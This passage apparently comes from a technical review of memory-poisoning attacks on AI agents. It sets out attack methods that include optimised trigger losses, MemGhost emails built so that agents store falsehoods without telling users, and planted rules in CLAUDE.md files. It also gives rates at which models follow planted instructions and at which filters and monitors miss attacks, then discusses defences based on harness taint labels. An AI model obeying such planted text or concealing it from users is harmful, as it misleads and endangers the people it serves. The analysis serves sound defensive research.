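| Attack class | What the planted text contains | Cases | Write rate, OpenClaw | Write rate, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to save something | 600 | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Conditional command | An instruction to save something if the user says yes | 600 | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Repetition before compaction | One claim made at least three times in different words | 600 | 45.1% | 85.2% |
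| Policy-conformant fact | A false statement that sounds worth keeping | 600 | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False precedent | A record of a successful task that never took place | 600 | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Skill insertion | A task with a harmful step, for the agent to save as a skill | 240 | Not applicable | 58.3% |
| Average | | | 34.3% | 66.7% |

The false payment rule is a policy-conformant fact, the class with the largest gap between the agents. Both agents ran GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings, so the difference between 8% and 64.5% must come from the software around the model, including its prompts.

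Conditional commands worked much better than plain ones on OpenClaw. Rehberger's attack on Gemini suggests this is because the user has just said yes when the agent writes the memory entry, which makes the write look authorised.

Dash and colleagues attribute HERMES's higher rates to a broader retention policy and to a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters that an attacker can easily reach. The first explanation fits the results for false facts and false precedents. The second is harder to reconcile with the current documentation. Nous Research writes there that the agent's notes can hold at most 2,200 characters and are not compacted automatically. When the notes are full, the agent has to shorten or delete entries itself. The software may have changed since Dash and colleagues studied it in the spring of 2026.

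HERMES also loads its notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. The tested version of OpenClaw searched its memory only when the agent called a search tool. Automatic loading doesn't make the agent more likely to write to memory, but it puts every poisoned entry into the input of later sessions, whatever the user asks. An agent that writes freely and loads its notes automatically therefore stores more false entries and reads each one more often.

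OpenClaw has since started loading its main memory file automatically, unless it has recorded the file as untrusted. The benchmark compares two designs from early 2026, so it is a poor guide to which product is safer now.

Developers have a reason to let agents write to memory freely, since an agent that saves little will forget things the user wanted it to keep. MPBench did not measure how much OpenClaw's more cautious policy reduced the agent's usefulness.

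The rates could be too high or too low. A stronger model might store fewer false entries. But for email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark put the planted text in a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Agents in real use may get no such warning, so they might store more false entries.

### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the planted text has a pattern that a detector could recognise, such as "remember", "from now on" or a condition attached to the user's reply. This group includes the two kinds of command and the repetition attack. Weak-signal attacks, which include false facts, false precedents and skill insertions, read like legitimate content.

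On OpenClaw, attacks that avoided recognisable wording (weak-signal attacks) had an average write rate of 20%, compared with 44% for strong-signal attacks. On HERMES, the averages were nearly the same, at 65% and 68%.

Dash and colleagues then tested four prompt-injection filters on these attacks: PromptArmor, CommandSans and DataFilter, described earlier, and PIGuard, a small classifier that detects injections. PromptArmor's guard model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was much larger than the others.

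| Filter | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | All attacks detected | False alarms on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 23.0% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, and the others missed at least 70%. CommandSans's false alarms may be partly due to the test material. Some of the harmless cases contain information that the user wanted the agent to save, and a filter that removes every instruction to an AI system would probably flag a request to save it.

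Dash and colleagues retrained PIGuard and CommandSans on memory attacks and adapted PromptArmor to them, with limited success. PromptArmor's overall detection fell to 61.6%, while CommandSans's rose to 61% and its false alarms fell to 8.7%. They conclude that the weakness is structural, because weak-signal text contains nothing that distinguishes it from legitimate text. PIGuard is a partial exception, since its detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, although its false alarms also rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. It may have learned real signs of an attack, or only patterns typical of the language model that generated the test cases.

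Even PromptArmor's 1% of false alarms becomes a burden when poisoned files are rare. Suppose the factory's assistant processes 10,000 files, of which 10 are poisoned. With a detection rate of 67.67%, the filter catches about 7 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless files, which makes about 100 false alarms. In general, if a filter detects a share d of poisoned files and flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share π of all files is poisoned, then the share of alarms that are right is

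dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.063, or about one in sixteen. If half the files were poisoned, more than 98% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. If all ten poisoned files held weak-signal text like the payment rule, the filter would catch only about four of them, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

Someone at the factory could check 107 flagged files, but they might stop looking closely after many harmless ones. A false alarm does less damage if the harness holds back only the memory write and still lets the assistant answer questions about the file.

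### Attacks that survive extraction

Memory software that extracts and rewrites facts gives some accidental protection. AgentPoison, the 2024 attack described earlier, pairs a false record with a trigger phrase so that a later request containing the phrase retrieves the record. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on three systems that extract facts before storing them (Mem0, A-Mem and LangMem). The extracting model often dropped the trigger as meaningless, reworded it or stored it separately from the false statement, so a later request containing the trigger no longer retrieved the statement.

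MemPoison, an attack published in May 2026, gets around all three problems. The attacker first writes a sentence in which the false statement depends on the trigger, so that the extracting model keeps them together as one fact. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names unchanged when rewriting text. Finally, a program adjusts the trigger so that sentences containing it have similar vectors, far from those of ordinary memories.

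The program does this by minimising two quantities. Let τ be the trigger and s₁ to s_B a set of sample texts. T(τ, sᵢ) is a sentence that joins the trigger to a sample, and E(·) is its vector. The first quantity is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean μ:

L_conc = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − μ‖²

A small value means that any sentence containing the trigger ends up in nearly the same place, so a request containing it will retrieve the planted memory. The second quantity penalises sentences that come within a distance δ of the centres c₁ to c_N of ordinary memories:

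L_iso = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − cₙ‖)

If δ is 1, a sentence at a distance of 0.7 from a centre adds a penalty of 0.3, and one at a distance of 1.2 adds none. The penalty keeps the planted memory out of answers to ordinary questions, where somebody might notice it.

Wang and colleagues planted one entry among 2,000 genuine ones in a personal, a medical and a financial assistant. These are averages over the three:

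| Memory system | AgentPoison, write rate | AgentPoison, end-to-end success | MemPoison, write rate | MemPoison, end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 44% | 15% | 99% | 90% |
| LangMem | 63% | under 1% | 97% | 80% |
| Mem0 | 22% | under 1% | 96% | 93% |

The sentence that joins the trigger to the false statement matters most. When Wang and colleagues left out that sentence and placed the trigger and false statement side by side, Mem0 stored both in about half the attempts, but none of the attacks succeeded.

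In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also planted the false statement without a trigger, and the three systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. These attacks failed because none of the later test requests retrieved the statement. But a trigger is needed only when the later request is about something else. This makes the result more worrying for the factory, where a colleague who asks how to pay the pump supplier is already asking about the subject of the false rule. Extraction that discards strange phrases would not stop a rule written in plain business English.

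Two general-purpose defences did little against MemPoison. One discards memory entries with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. At its strictest setting, it cut the attack's end-to-end success to 40%, but the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The other defence uses a second model to rewrite the entries and the user's requests. It almost completely stopped another attack, AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

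In these experiments the attacker planted the entry through conversation. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared document or an email could also plant it, and that another document could later trigger it, but they didn't measure how often this works. For example, an attacker might put an invented company name in a shared PDF, then trigger the entry with a forged invoice that repeats the name.

Wang and colleagues also attacked HERMES through its chat window, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. HERMES stored it every time when running on GPT-4o or any of three Chinese models, and 83% of the time on GPT-5.4. On Claude Opus 4.6, it stored the recommendation only 20% of the time, and 12% of attacks succeeded end to end. When separate memory software did the writing and Opus 4.6 only answered from the stored entries, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The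 researchers infer that a model's safety training helps more when the model chooses what to store than when it answers from entries already in memory. The two tests used different agents and content, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives developers a reason to test the model that writes the memories as carefully as the one that answers the user, especially since memory software often gives the writing to a separate, cheaper model.

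## Whether a false memory is recalled and acted on later

Once stored, the false payment rule costs the factory nothing until the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. Let w be the write rate, r the recall rate (the share of stored entries that the harness later retrieves) and u the use rate (the share of retrieved entries that change what the agent does). The end-to-end success rate is then

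w × r × u

The rates that Dash and colleagues measured on OpenClaw and HERMES cover only w.

### Storing invented facts about the user

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages. Their attacker controls only one document. The user uploads it with an ordinary question, and text inside it is meant to make the assistant store an invented statement about the user. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a target memory, using material such as emails, court decisions, company filings and code. In 500 cases, the target was a preference, belief or personal detail, such as preferring Pepsi to Coca-Cola. In the other 200, it was a working habit meant to change an agent's actions, such as leaving a liability clause out of job offers.

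Every attack put the same wording around the target memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found this wording by having a language model propose versions and test them on a cheap stand-in assistant, while a second copy of the model explained the failures. About 200 rounds produced 30 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on two older Claude models. They compared it with a simpler attack that places the target memory in a made-up customer review.

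They also compared models that call the memory tool themselves with a design in which a separate model, the memory manager, decides what to store after the assistant has answered. These are the write rates for the optimised wording:

| Model | Preferences and beliefs, own tool | Preferences and beliefs, separate manager | Agent actions, own tool | Agent actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
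| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

With the simpler attack, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored 62% to 79% of the preferences and beliefs, the two GPT models stored fewer than 5%, and Sonnet 4.6 stored none. The rates for agent actions may be lower partly because the researchers searched for the wording using only preferences, beliefs and personal details.

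The separate manager receives the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document, so a planted statement reaches memory only if the assistant first repeats it in some form. On a smaller sample, the write rate averaged 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used for the figures in the table. A developer could lower the risk considerably by changing only the manager.

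When Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction. The GPT models usually ignored the instruction without mentioning it, so the user would not learn that the file was poisoned.

### Related and unrelated questions

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the target memories and started new sessions without the documents. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. A language model chose which stored entries to retrieve. The ranges below cover the six models:

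| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, preferences and beliefs | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Recall, agent actions | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Use, preferences and beliefs | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Use, agent actions | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but its tables show that the range is how often the model used entries already in its input.

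An attacker can make recall more likely by phrasing the entry like the questions people will ask. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this by generating paraphrases m of the target memory and keeping the one with the highest average similarity to a set of likely questions q₁ to qₙ:

(1/n) Σᵢ sim(m, qᵢ)

A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning.

The low recall for unrelated requests depends on a model that can decide to retrieve nothing, which a top-k embedding search cannot do. When Pulipaka and colleagues used such a search on stores of 40 to 60 memories, it returned the false working habits for at least 98% of unrelated requests at k = 5. They attribute this to the similarity between planted habits and the kinds of request people give to agents. The search returned false preferences and beliefs for 3% to 6% of unrelated requests at k = 5, and for 34% to 44% at k = 15.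 If a design loads every memory into every session, recall is 100% by definition.

The false memories that models used mostly looked like helpful background, such as a constraint or a step in a procedure. A model can follow such an entry and still appear to do what the user asked. The payment rule is one example, since it supplies a detail the task needs. The use rate also varied with the type of work, from 9% for agents managing social media to 59% for corporate finance and 90% for server administration. Entries designed to leak data were among the hardest to get stored, but once they were in the input, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind. Developers who rely on a model's caution when it writes to memory may therefore find it less cautious when it uses what was stored.

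### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.5, with false preferences and beliefs and a related question, the separately measured rates give

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same attacks through all the stages and measured 58%:

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 ≈ 0.58

The two results differ because multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate is measured on just the entries that passed the previous stage. The 54% use rate was measured with all 100 false memories placed in the model's input, including some that the memory manager would have left out. The answering model is probably more likely to use entries that the manager selects as relevant. With only 100 cases, part of the difference could also be due to chance.

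These are the results of following the attacks through, for related requests and models that write their own memories:

| Model | Written | Recalled | Used | End-to-end, preferences and beliefs | End-to-end, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60% |
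| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69% | 66% |

The first three columns of percentages refer to preferences and beliefs. There, Sonnet 4.6 had a lower write rate than GPT-5.4 but a higher end-to-end rate, because it used a far larger share of what it had stored. For agent actions, Sonnet 4.6 stored only three of the 100 false entries, but the manager later retrieved all three and the agent acted on each of them.

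### Warnings, markers and scanners

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four defences that change only the text given to the model. One adds a short warning to the system prompt against saving anything because a document asks for it. Another uses a longer warning that a search program improved by trial and error. The researchers also put spotlighting-style markers around the document, and combined these markers with the short warning. They then repeated their search for an attack wording with each defence in place. The table gives write rates for preferences and beliefs, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one:

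| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Optimised warning | 0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Short warning and markers | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

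Gemini 3.1 Pro stored almost nothing with any of these defences. Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing except with the short warning, where the rates were 21% and 6.6%. A company using either model might conclude that prompting solves the problem, but the same prompt would leave it exposed if it used DeepSeek.

The adaptive attack on the markers imitated them, so the model could not easily tell where the untrusted text ended. In several cases, the adaptive attack did worse than the original attack, which suggests the search was not exhaustive and a determined attacker might do better than these figures.

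The optimised warning tells the model to save something only if the user asks for it in their own typed message. Models given this warning still saved what users directly told them to remember, but that test doesn't measure what users would lose if the assistant stopped noting useful facts on its own.

Pulipaka and colleagues also had a separate language model scan documents for planted instructions before the assistant read them. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the planted text. The test attacks came from twenty templates built around instructions, such as a hidden request to update the user's profile, so the score is a poor guide to how well a scanner would detect a plain false statement like the payment rule. A small classifier trained on a model's activations also separated hostile from harmless documents well with as few as 125 training examples.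 This method requires access to those activations, and a classifier built for one model performed no better than chance on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' activations.

### Why the live tests succeeded so often

Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some attacks by hand in the ordinary web versions of three assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 in 24 of 25, and Kimi K2.6 in 22 of 25. The result for Claude seems hard to reconcile with write rates of 64% and 6.5% in the benchmark.

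This is because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the benchmark. Suppose 13 of 200 attacks (6.5%) work in a laboratory copy of an assistant, and 12 of those 13 also work on the real product. The second figure shows that the copy resembles the product, but gives no information about the other 187 attacks. However, an attacker could make the same selection by practising on a personal account and sending only the documents that worked, so the live result may be more relevant against a patient attacker.

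### Rules already planted in a coding agent's files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, had much less success getting outside content into memory. They tried to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own instruction and memory files, and concluded that this was difficult. They give no counts for these early attempts and say only that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". They tested simple attacks on two coding agents, so optimised attacks might do better.

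They therefore assumed for their main experiments that the hostile text was already in a file. Programmers often copy CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files from public collections, and a copied file can contain a rule that nobody noticed. Ordinary malware can also write to the files. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco researchers in which a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, altered Claude Code's MEMORY.md files and a setting that takes effect whenever the user sends a prompt. The changes survived across projects and restarts until Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. Because the package changed the files directly, the model had no opportunity to refuse.

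The experiments used the workspace of a fictional software engineer. The researchers planted one of three rules, gave the agent an ordinary task and counted how often it followed the rule in ten trials:

| Model | Add code that prints the user's private key | Install a package version with known security flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
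| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models always refused the obvious instruction to steal a key but usually installed the flawed package, because the rule to install it looked like normal project guidance. A plausible payment rule is more like the package rule than the instruction to steal a key. GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package doesn't indicate caution, because the model accepted the rule without running the installation. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

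Opus 4.7 recognised the credit-card rule partly because another file contained an instruction to stay neutral between brands. The factory's rule to check new bank details by phone might help in the same way if it is also in the model's input.

In ten sequences of three sessions each, Opus 4.7 never added the code that printed the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every sequence, where it could affect a later session with a weaker model. Haiku 4.5 followed that rule in 60% of first attempts and in all later ones, when its own earlier code already contained the hostile lines. Gadgil and colleagues think this precedent made the model less suspicious. The same test had produced 80% in the single-session experiment, which shows how much results from ten trials can vary by chance.

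### One email and no user watching

An optimised attack can get past an agent that resists simple ones. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called MemGhost to write a single email that makes a personal agent store a chosen falsehood without telling the user. They trained it on an imitation agent, using a reward that multiplied a score for what the agent stored by a score for how little the agent's reply revealed. An entry in a file loaded every session scored five times as much as one the agent would have to search for.

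Personal agents often check email in the background, perhaps every hour, and contact the user only about something urgent. Zhang and colleagues compared this with mail that the agent read at the user's request. They used 56 cases that MemGhost had not seen in training. In this test, end-to-end success also required the agent's reply to reveal nothing about the attack:

| Agent and model | How the agent read the email | Written | End-to-end success |
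|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | In the background | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | At the user's request | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | In the background | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | At the user's request | 51.8% | 48.2% |

Five hand-written attacks never succeeded against either agent. An automated search that tested and revised each email separately reached a 40% success rate on OpenClaw in the background but never succeeded on Sonnet 4.6.

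The end-to-end rates are high partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They wrote 200 false memories, inserted each directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. If the 92 discarded memories count as failures, the 87.5% for that agent becomes roughly

(108/200) × 87.5% ≈ 47%

This is a fairer estimate for a falsehood that nobody has tested beforehand. An attacker with a similar agent could run the same test and discard the weak falsehoods.

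MemGhost's emails also worked when Mem0 replaced the file-based memory of OpenClaw and HERMES. In background runs, the end-to-end success rate was 85.7% on both agents. DataSentinel, which detects injected instructions, missed 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, a model that audits the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

Asking the agent to list what it had checked and done made the attack much easier to notice. On OpenClaw, end-to-end success fell to 1.8% because the reply usually revealed the attack. But the agent still stored the falsehood in 68% of cases and acted on it later in 48%. The request therefore protects users only if they read the report and delete the false memory. When the agent checks email in the background, no user is there to make the request.

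### Corrupted facts and repeated chances

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, tested corrupted facts, such as a false account number, alongside delayed instructions in a benchmark of 1,896 cases called Sleeper Attack. Language models simulated most of the tools, so the agents could attempt payments and account changes without real consequences. These are average success rates for seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

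| Attack | Takes effect at once | Waits in conversation history | Waits in memory | Waits in a saved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction for a later task | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask the user for missing details, then misuse them | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but with a product number that the attacker had supplied, so it deleted the wrong item. A check that compares the agent's action with the user's request would approve the deletion unless it also verified the product number.

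Attempts to write to memory were again a poor guide to harm. Given instructions for a later task, the agents tried to update their memory in 84% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 32%. Some of the failures were temporary. Li and colleagues retested attacks that had been stored but had not succeeded, giving the agent another triggering request in a new session. For corrupted facts in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of stored entries that had succeeded rose from 61% to 94%.

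The product w × r × u therefore describes a single later request. If the factory pays n invoices and each gives the stored rule an independent chance to work, the probability of at least one wrong payment is

w × (1 − (1 − ru)ⁿ)

With GPT-5.5's figures of w = 1 and ru = 0.58, the probability is 58% for one invoice and about 93% for three. The 93% figure assumes that the chances are independent, but they are not fully so, because a model may ignore the same entry each time for the same reason. For delayed instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's saved skills, the extra request raised success only from 27% to 29%.

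As the number of interactions grew to 20, the attack success rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1% for corrupted facts in saved skills, but from 62.7% to 40.7% for those in the conversation history. Li and colleagues also reproduced the attacks in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working files and databases. Corrupted facts succeeded there in 60% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 74% with DeepSeek V3.2. In the simulated benchmark, a monitor that checked incoming text and proposed memory updates cut the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

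### What accounts for the different rates

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in two of these studies, and its write rate ranges from zero to 73%. Since the model is the same throughout, the differences must come from the attack, the false memory and the software around the model:

| Route into memory | Attack | Write rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded document, false preference or belief, model's own tool | Simple | 0% |
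| Uploaded document, false preference or belief, model's own tool | Optimised | 64.2% |
| Uploaded document, false preference or belief, separate manager | Optimised | 13.6% |
| Uploaded document, false working habit, model's own tool | Optimised | 6.5% |
| Email read at the user's request | Simple | 0% |
| Email read at the user's request | Optimised | 51.8% |
| Email read in the background | Optimised | 73.2% |

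Optimising the attack makes the largest difference, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Gadgil and colleagues, whose unsuccessful attempts were exploratory. The target also matters. Gadgil and colleagues tried to alter files that govern how a coding agent behaves, and they suspect that the agents treat those files as privileged. A chat assistant's memory tool is meant to collect small facts about the user, so a request to add one looks routine.

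The harness itself affects the write rate. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 from a copy of OpenAI's setup to copies of Anthropic's and Google's, its rate fell. The copies differed in how they presented documents, described the memory tool and separated trusted from untrusted text. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most of the false working habits in the more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also contributed to its resistance.

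Newer models have replaced most of the models in these tests, and the newer models' rates may be lower. A test with simple attacks would not show that they are, because Sonnet 4.6 resisted every hand-written email but stored the falsehood from most of MemGhost's emails.

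## Blocking or labelling memory writes that follow untrusted input

The write and use rates in those tests depended on the model, the attack's wording and the surrounding prompt, and an update to any of them can change the result. A developer can get steadier protection by putting it in the harness. Even if a file misleads the model, ordinary software then controls whether text that a stranger could have written may enter memory or lead to an action. One such rule switches off the memory tool once the assistant has read outside content, which would have stopped Rehberger's web-page attacks on ChatGPT.

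A rule like this doesn't depend on wording, so it applies to the false payment rule as much as to an obvious command. But the harness must track where each piece of text came from and what it has influenced since. Information-flow control, a method computer scientists developed in the 1970s, does this.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to agents. It gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as tainted or clean, depending on whether an attacker could have influenced it. The other records who may read it.

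When a model writes something, the harness can't tell which parts of the input affected the output. It therefore combines the labels of everything in the input and keeps the stricter result:

clean + clean = clean

clean + tainted = tainted

The harness lets someone read a text drawn from several sources only if they may read all of those sources. If Anna and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read a price list, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

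Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that makes bank payments, runs only if nothing tainted influenced the call. For a tool that sends data out, the harness may also check that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

On its own, this would make an agent nearly useless after it opened an outside file, because everything it wrote afterwards would be tainted. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. If the clerk asks the assistant to forward the supplier's terms to a manager, the model can choose the messaging tool, the manager's address and the variable without reading the PDF. The untrusted text then taints the message but not the choice of tool or recipient. If the clerk asks for a summary, a separate model with no tools reads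 the text and writes the summary to another variable. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile sentence in the text could still corrupt the summary, for example by leaving it empty.

When a plan depends on what a document contains, FIDES can restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer, so the untrusted text can influence the plan by only one bit. That answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but it can still be wrong. If the question were whether the payment needs a second approval, a wrong answer would be enough for the thief.

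CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also hides untrusted data from the planning model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may read a variable and accept the resulting restrictions. CaMeL writes the plan in a restricted form of Python and checks the origin of the data at each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python, such as types that are set only when the program runs, make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

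On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
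| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file taints the input, so the harness blocks the transaction. For example, FIDES would block a payment made according to a supplier's terms, whether those terms were genuine or false. Some other failures occurred because the model handled variables clumsily, and a stronger model did better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

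### An email that waits for a hundred sessions

FIDES tracks labels while the agent works on a task, but *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that these labels do not persist when the model turns what it has read into a memory entry. A month later, the supplier's account number would look like any other note. The harness therefore has to store the label with the entry. NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), similarly saves its record of tainted data at the end of one session and loads it in the next.

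*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested stored labels and three simpler rules on the email assistant described earlier, with its four memory designs: an explicit list, Mem0, a searchable index of old conversations and a sliding window. The attacker sends one email instructing the assistant to forward the user's message to the attacker when the user later discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant reads the email once and then goes through 100 harmless sessions. In the next session, the user mentions an income or an illness. The attack succeeds if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

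A search program optimised the email separately for each subject, memory design and defence. In each of up to 40 rounds, a language model proposed eight variants, the program tried each on a fresh copy of the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. The researchers then tested the best emails on twenty new cases, four for each of five subjects. Each case accounts for five percentage points, so small differences between rates mean little.

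With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases with Mem0, 85% with either the list or the searchable index, and 100% with the sliding window. Emails optimised against GPT-5-mini worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of cases with the searchable index, but in none with Mem0. The order of the harmless sessions affected the results considerably. When Das and colleagues shuffled them twenty times, the success rate with the searchable index had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

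### Four rules for the harness

The "user-prompt-only" rule stores what the user typed and discards the assistant's replies, which might repeat part of a hostile email. It cannot protect the explicit memory list, because the model writes that list and the email could determine what it writes.

"No-untrusted-write" lets the assistant write to memory until it calls a tool that reads outside content. The harness then silently skips every memory write for the rest of that session.

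The length cap limits each stored unit to 80 characters. A delayed instruction needs both a condition and an action, and the cap is meant to split them so that a later search returns one without the other. The researchers chose 80 because it was less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails they sampled. The cap doesn't apply to the sliding window, which has no separate entries.

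The last defence allows the write but labels it, and Das and colleagues call it the provable policy. The harness follows four rules:

1. A session starts clean and becomes tainted when the assistant reads outside content or recalls a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory takes the session's label at the time of writing.
4. In a tainted session, the harness blocks every tool that sends data out.

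Suppose the factory's assistant pays invoices by emailing instructions to the bank, and its harness counts uploaded files as outside content. The false payment rule would then have this history:

| Session | What the assistant reads or recalls | Session label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, delivery times | The supplier's PDF | Tainted | The harness stores the payment rule as a tainted memory |
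| 4 March, holiday rota | Nothing tainted | Clean | The assistant emails the rota to the staff |
| 2 April, pump invoice | The payment rule | Tainted | The harness blocks the email to the bank |

Anything the assistant stores after recalling the rule on 2 April is also tainted, so rewriting the rule in a new note does not remove the taint.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that the attack succeeded. Under rule 4, the email can go out on 2 April only if the session is clean. The planted text can have caused the email only if the assistant recalled it. But the assistant stored that text after reading the PDF, so under rules 1 to 3 the memory is tainted, and recalling it taints the April session. The session cannot be both clean and tainted, so the email cannot have gone out. The argument doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the attack, so optimising the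 attack doesn't help.

The proof assumes that the labels spread completely and that the harness recognises every tool that brings in outside content or can send data out. Das and colleagues exclude cases where an agent launders tainted content into a clean memory, as might happen if the assistant copied the account number into a spreadsheet and a later session read the spreadsheet as a trusted file. They also exclude covert channels, in which the arguments of a permitted tool carry information out.

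The memory design affects how far the label spreads. With the searchable index, a question about the holiday rota doesn't retrieve the payment rule, so the rule's label doesn't spread to that session. If the harness loads an explicit list into every session, one tainted entry would taint every session, and the assistant couldn't send email until somebody deleted the entry.

### The price in lost tasks

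To measure usefulness, Das and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmless task and averaged the success rates. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable index:

| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
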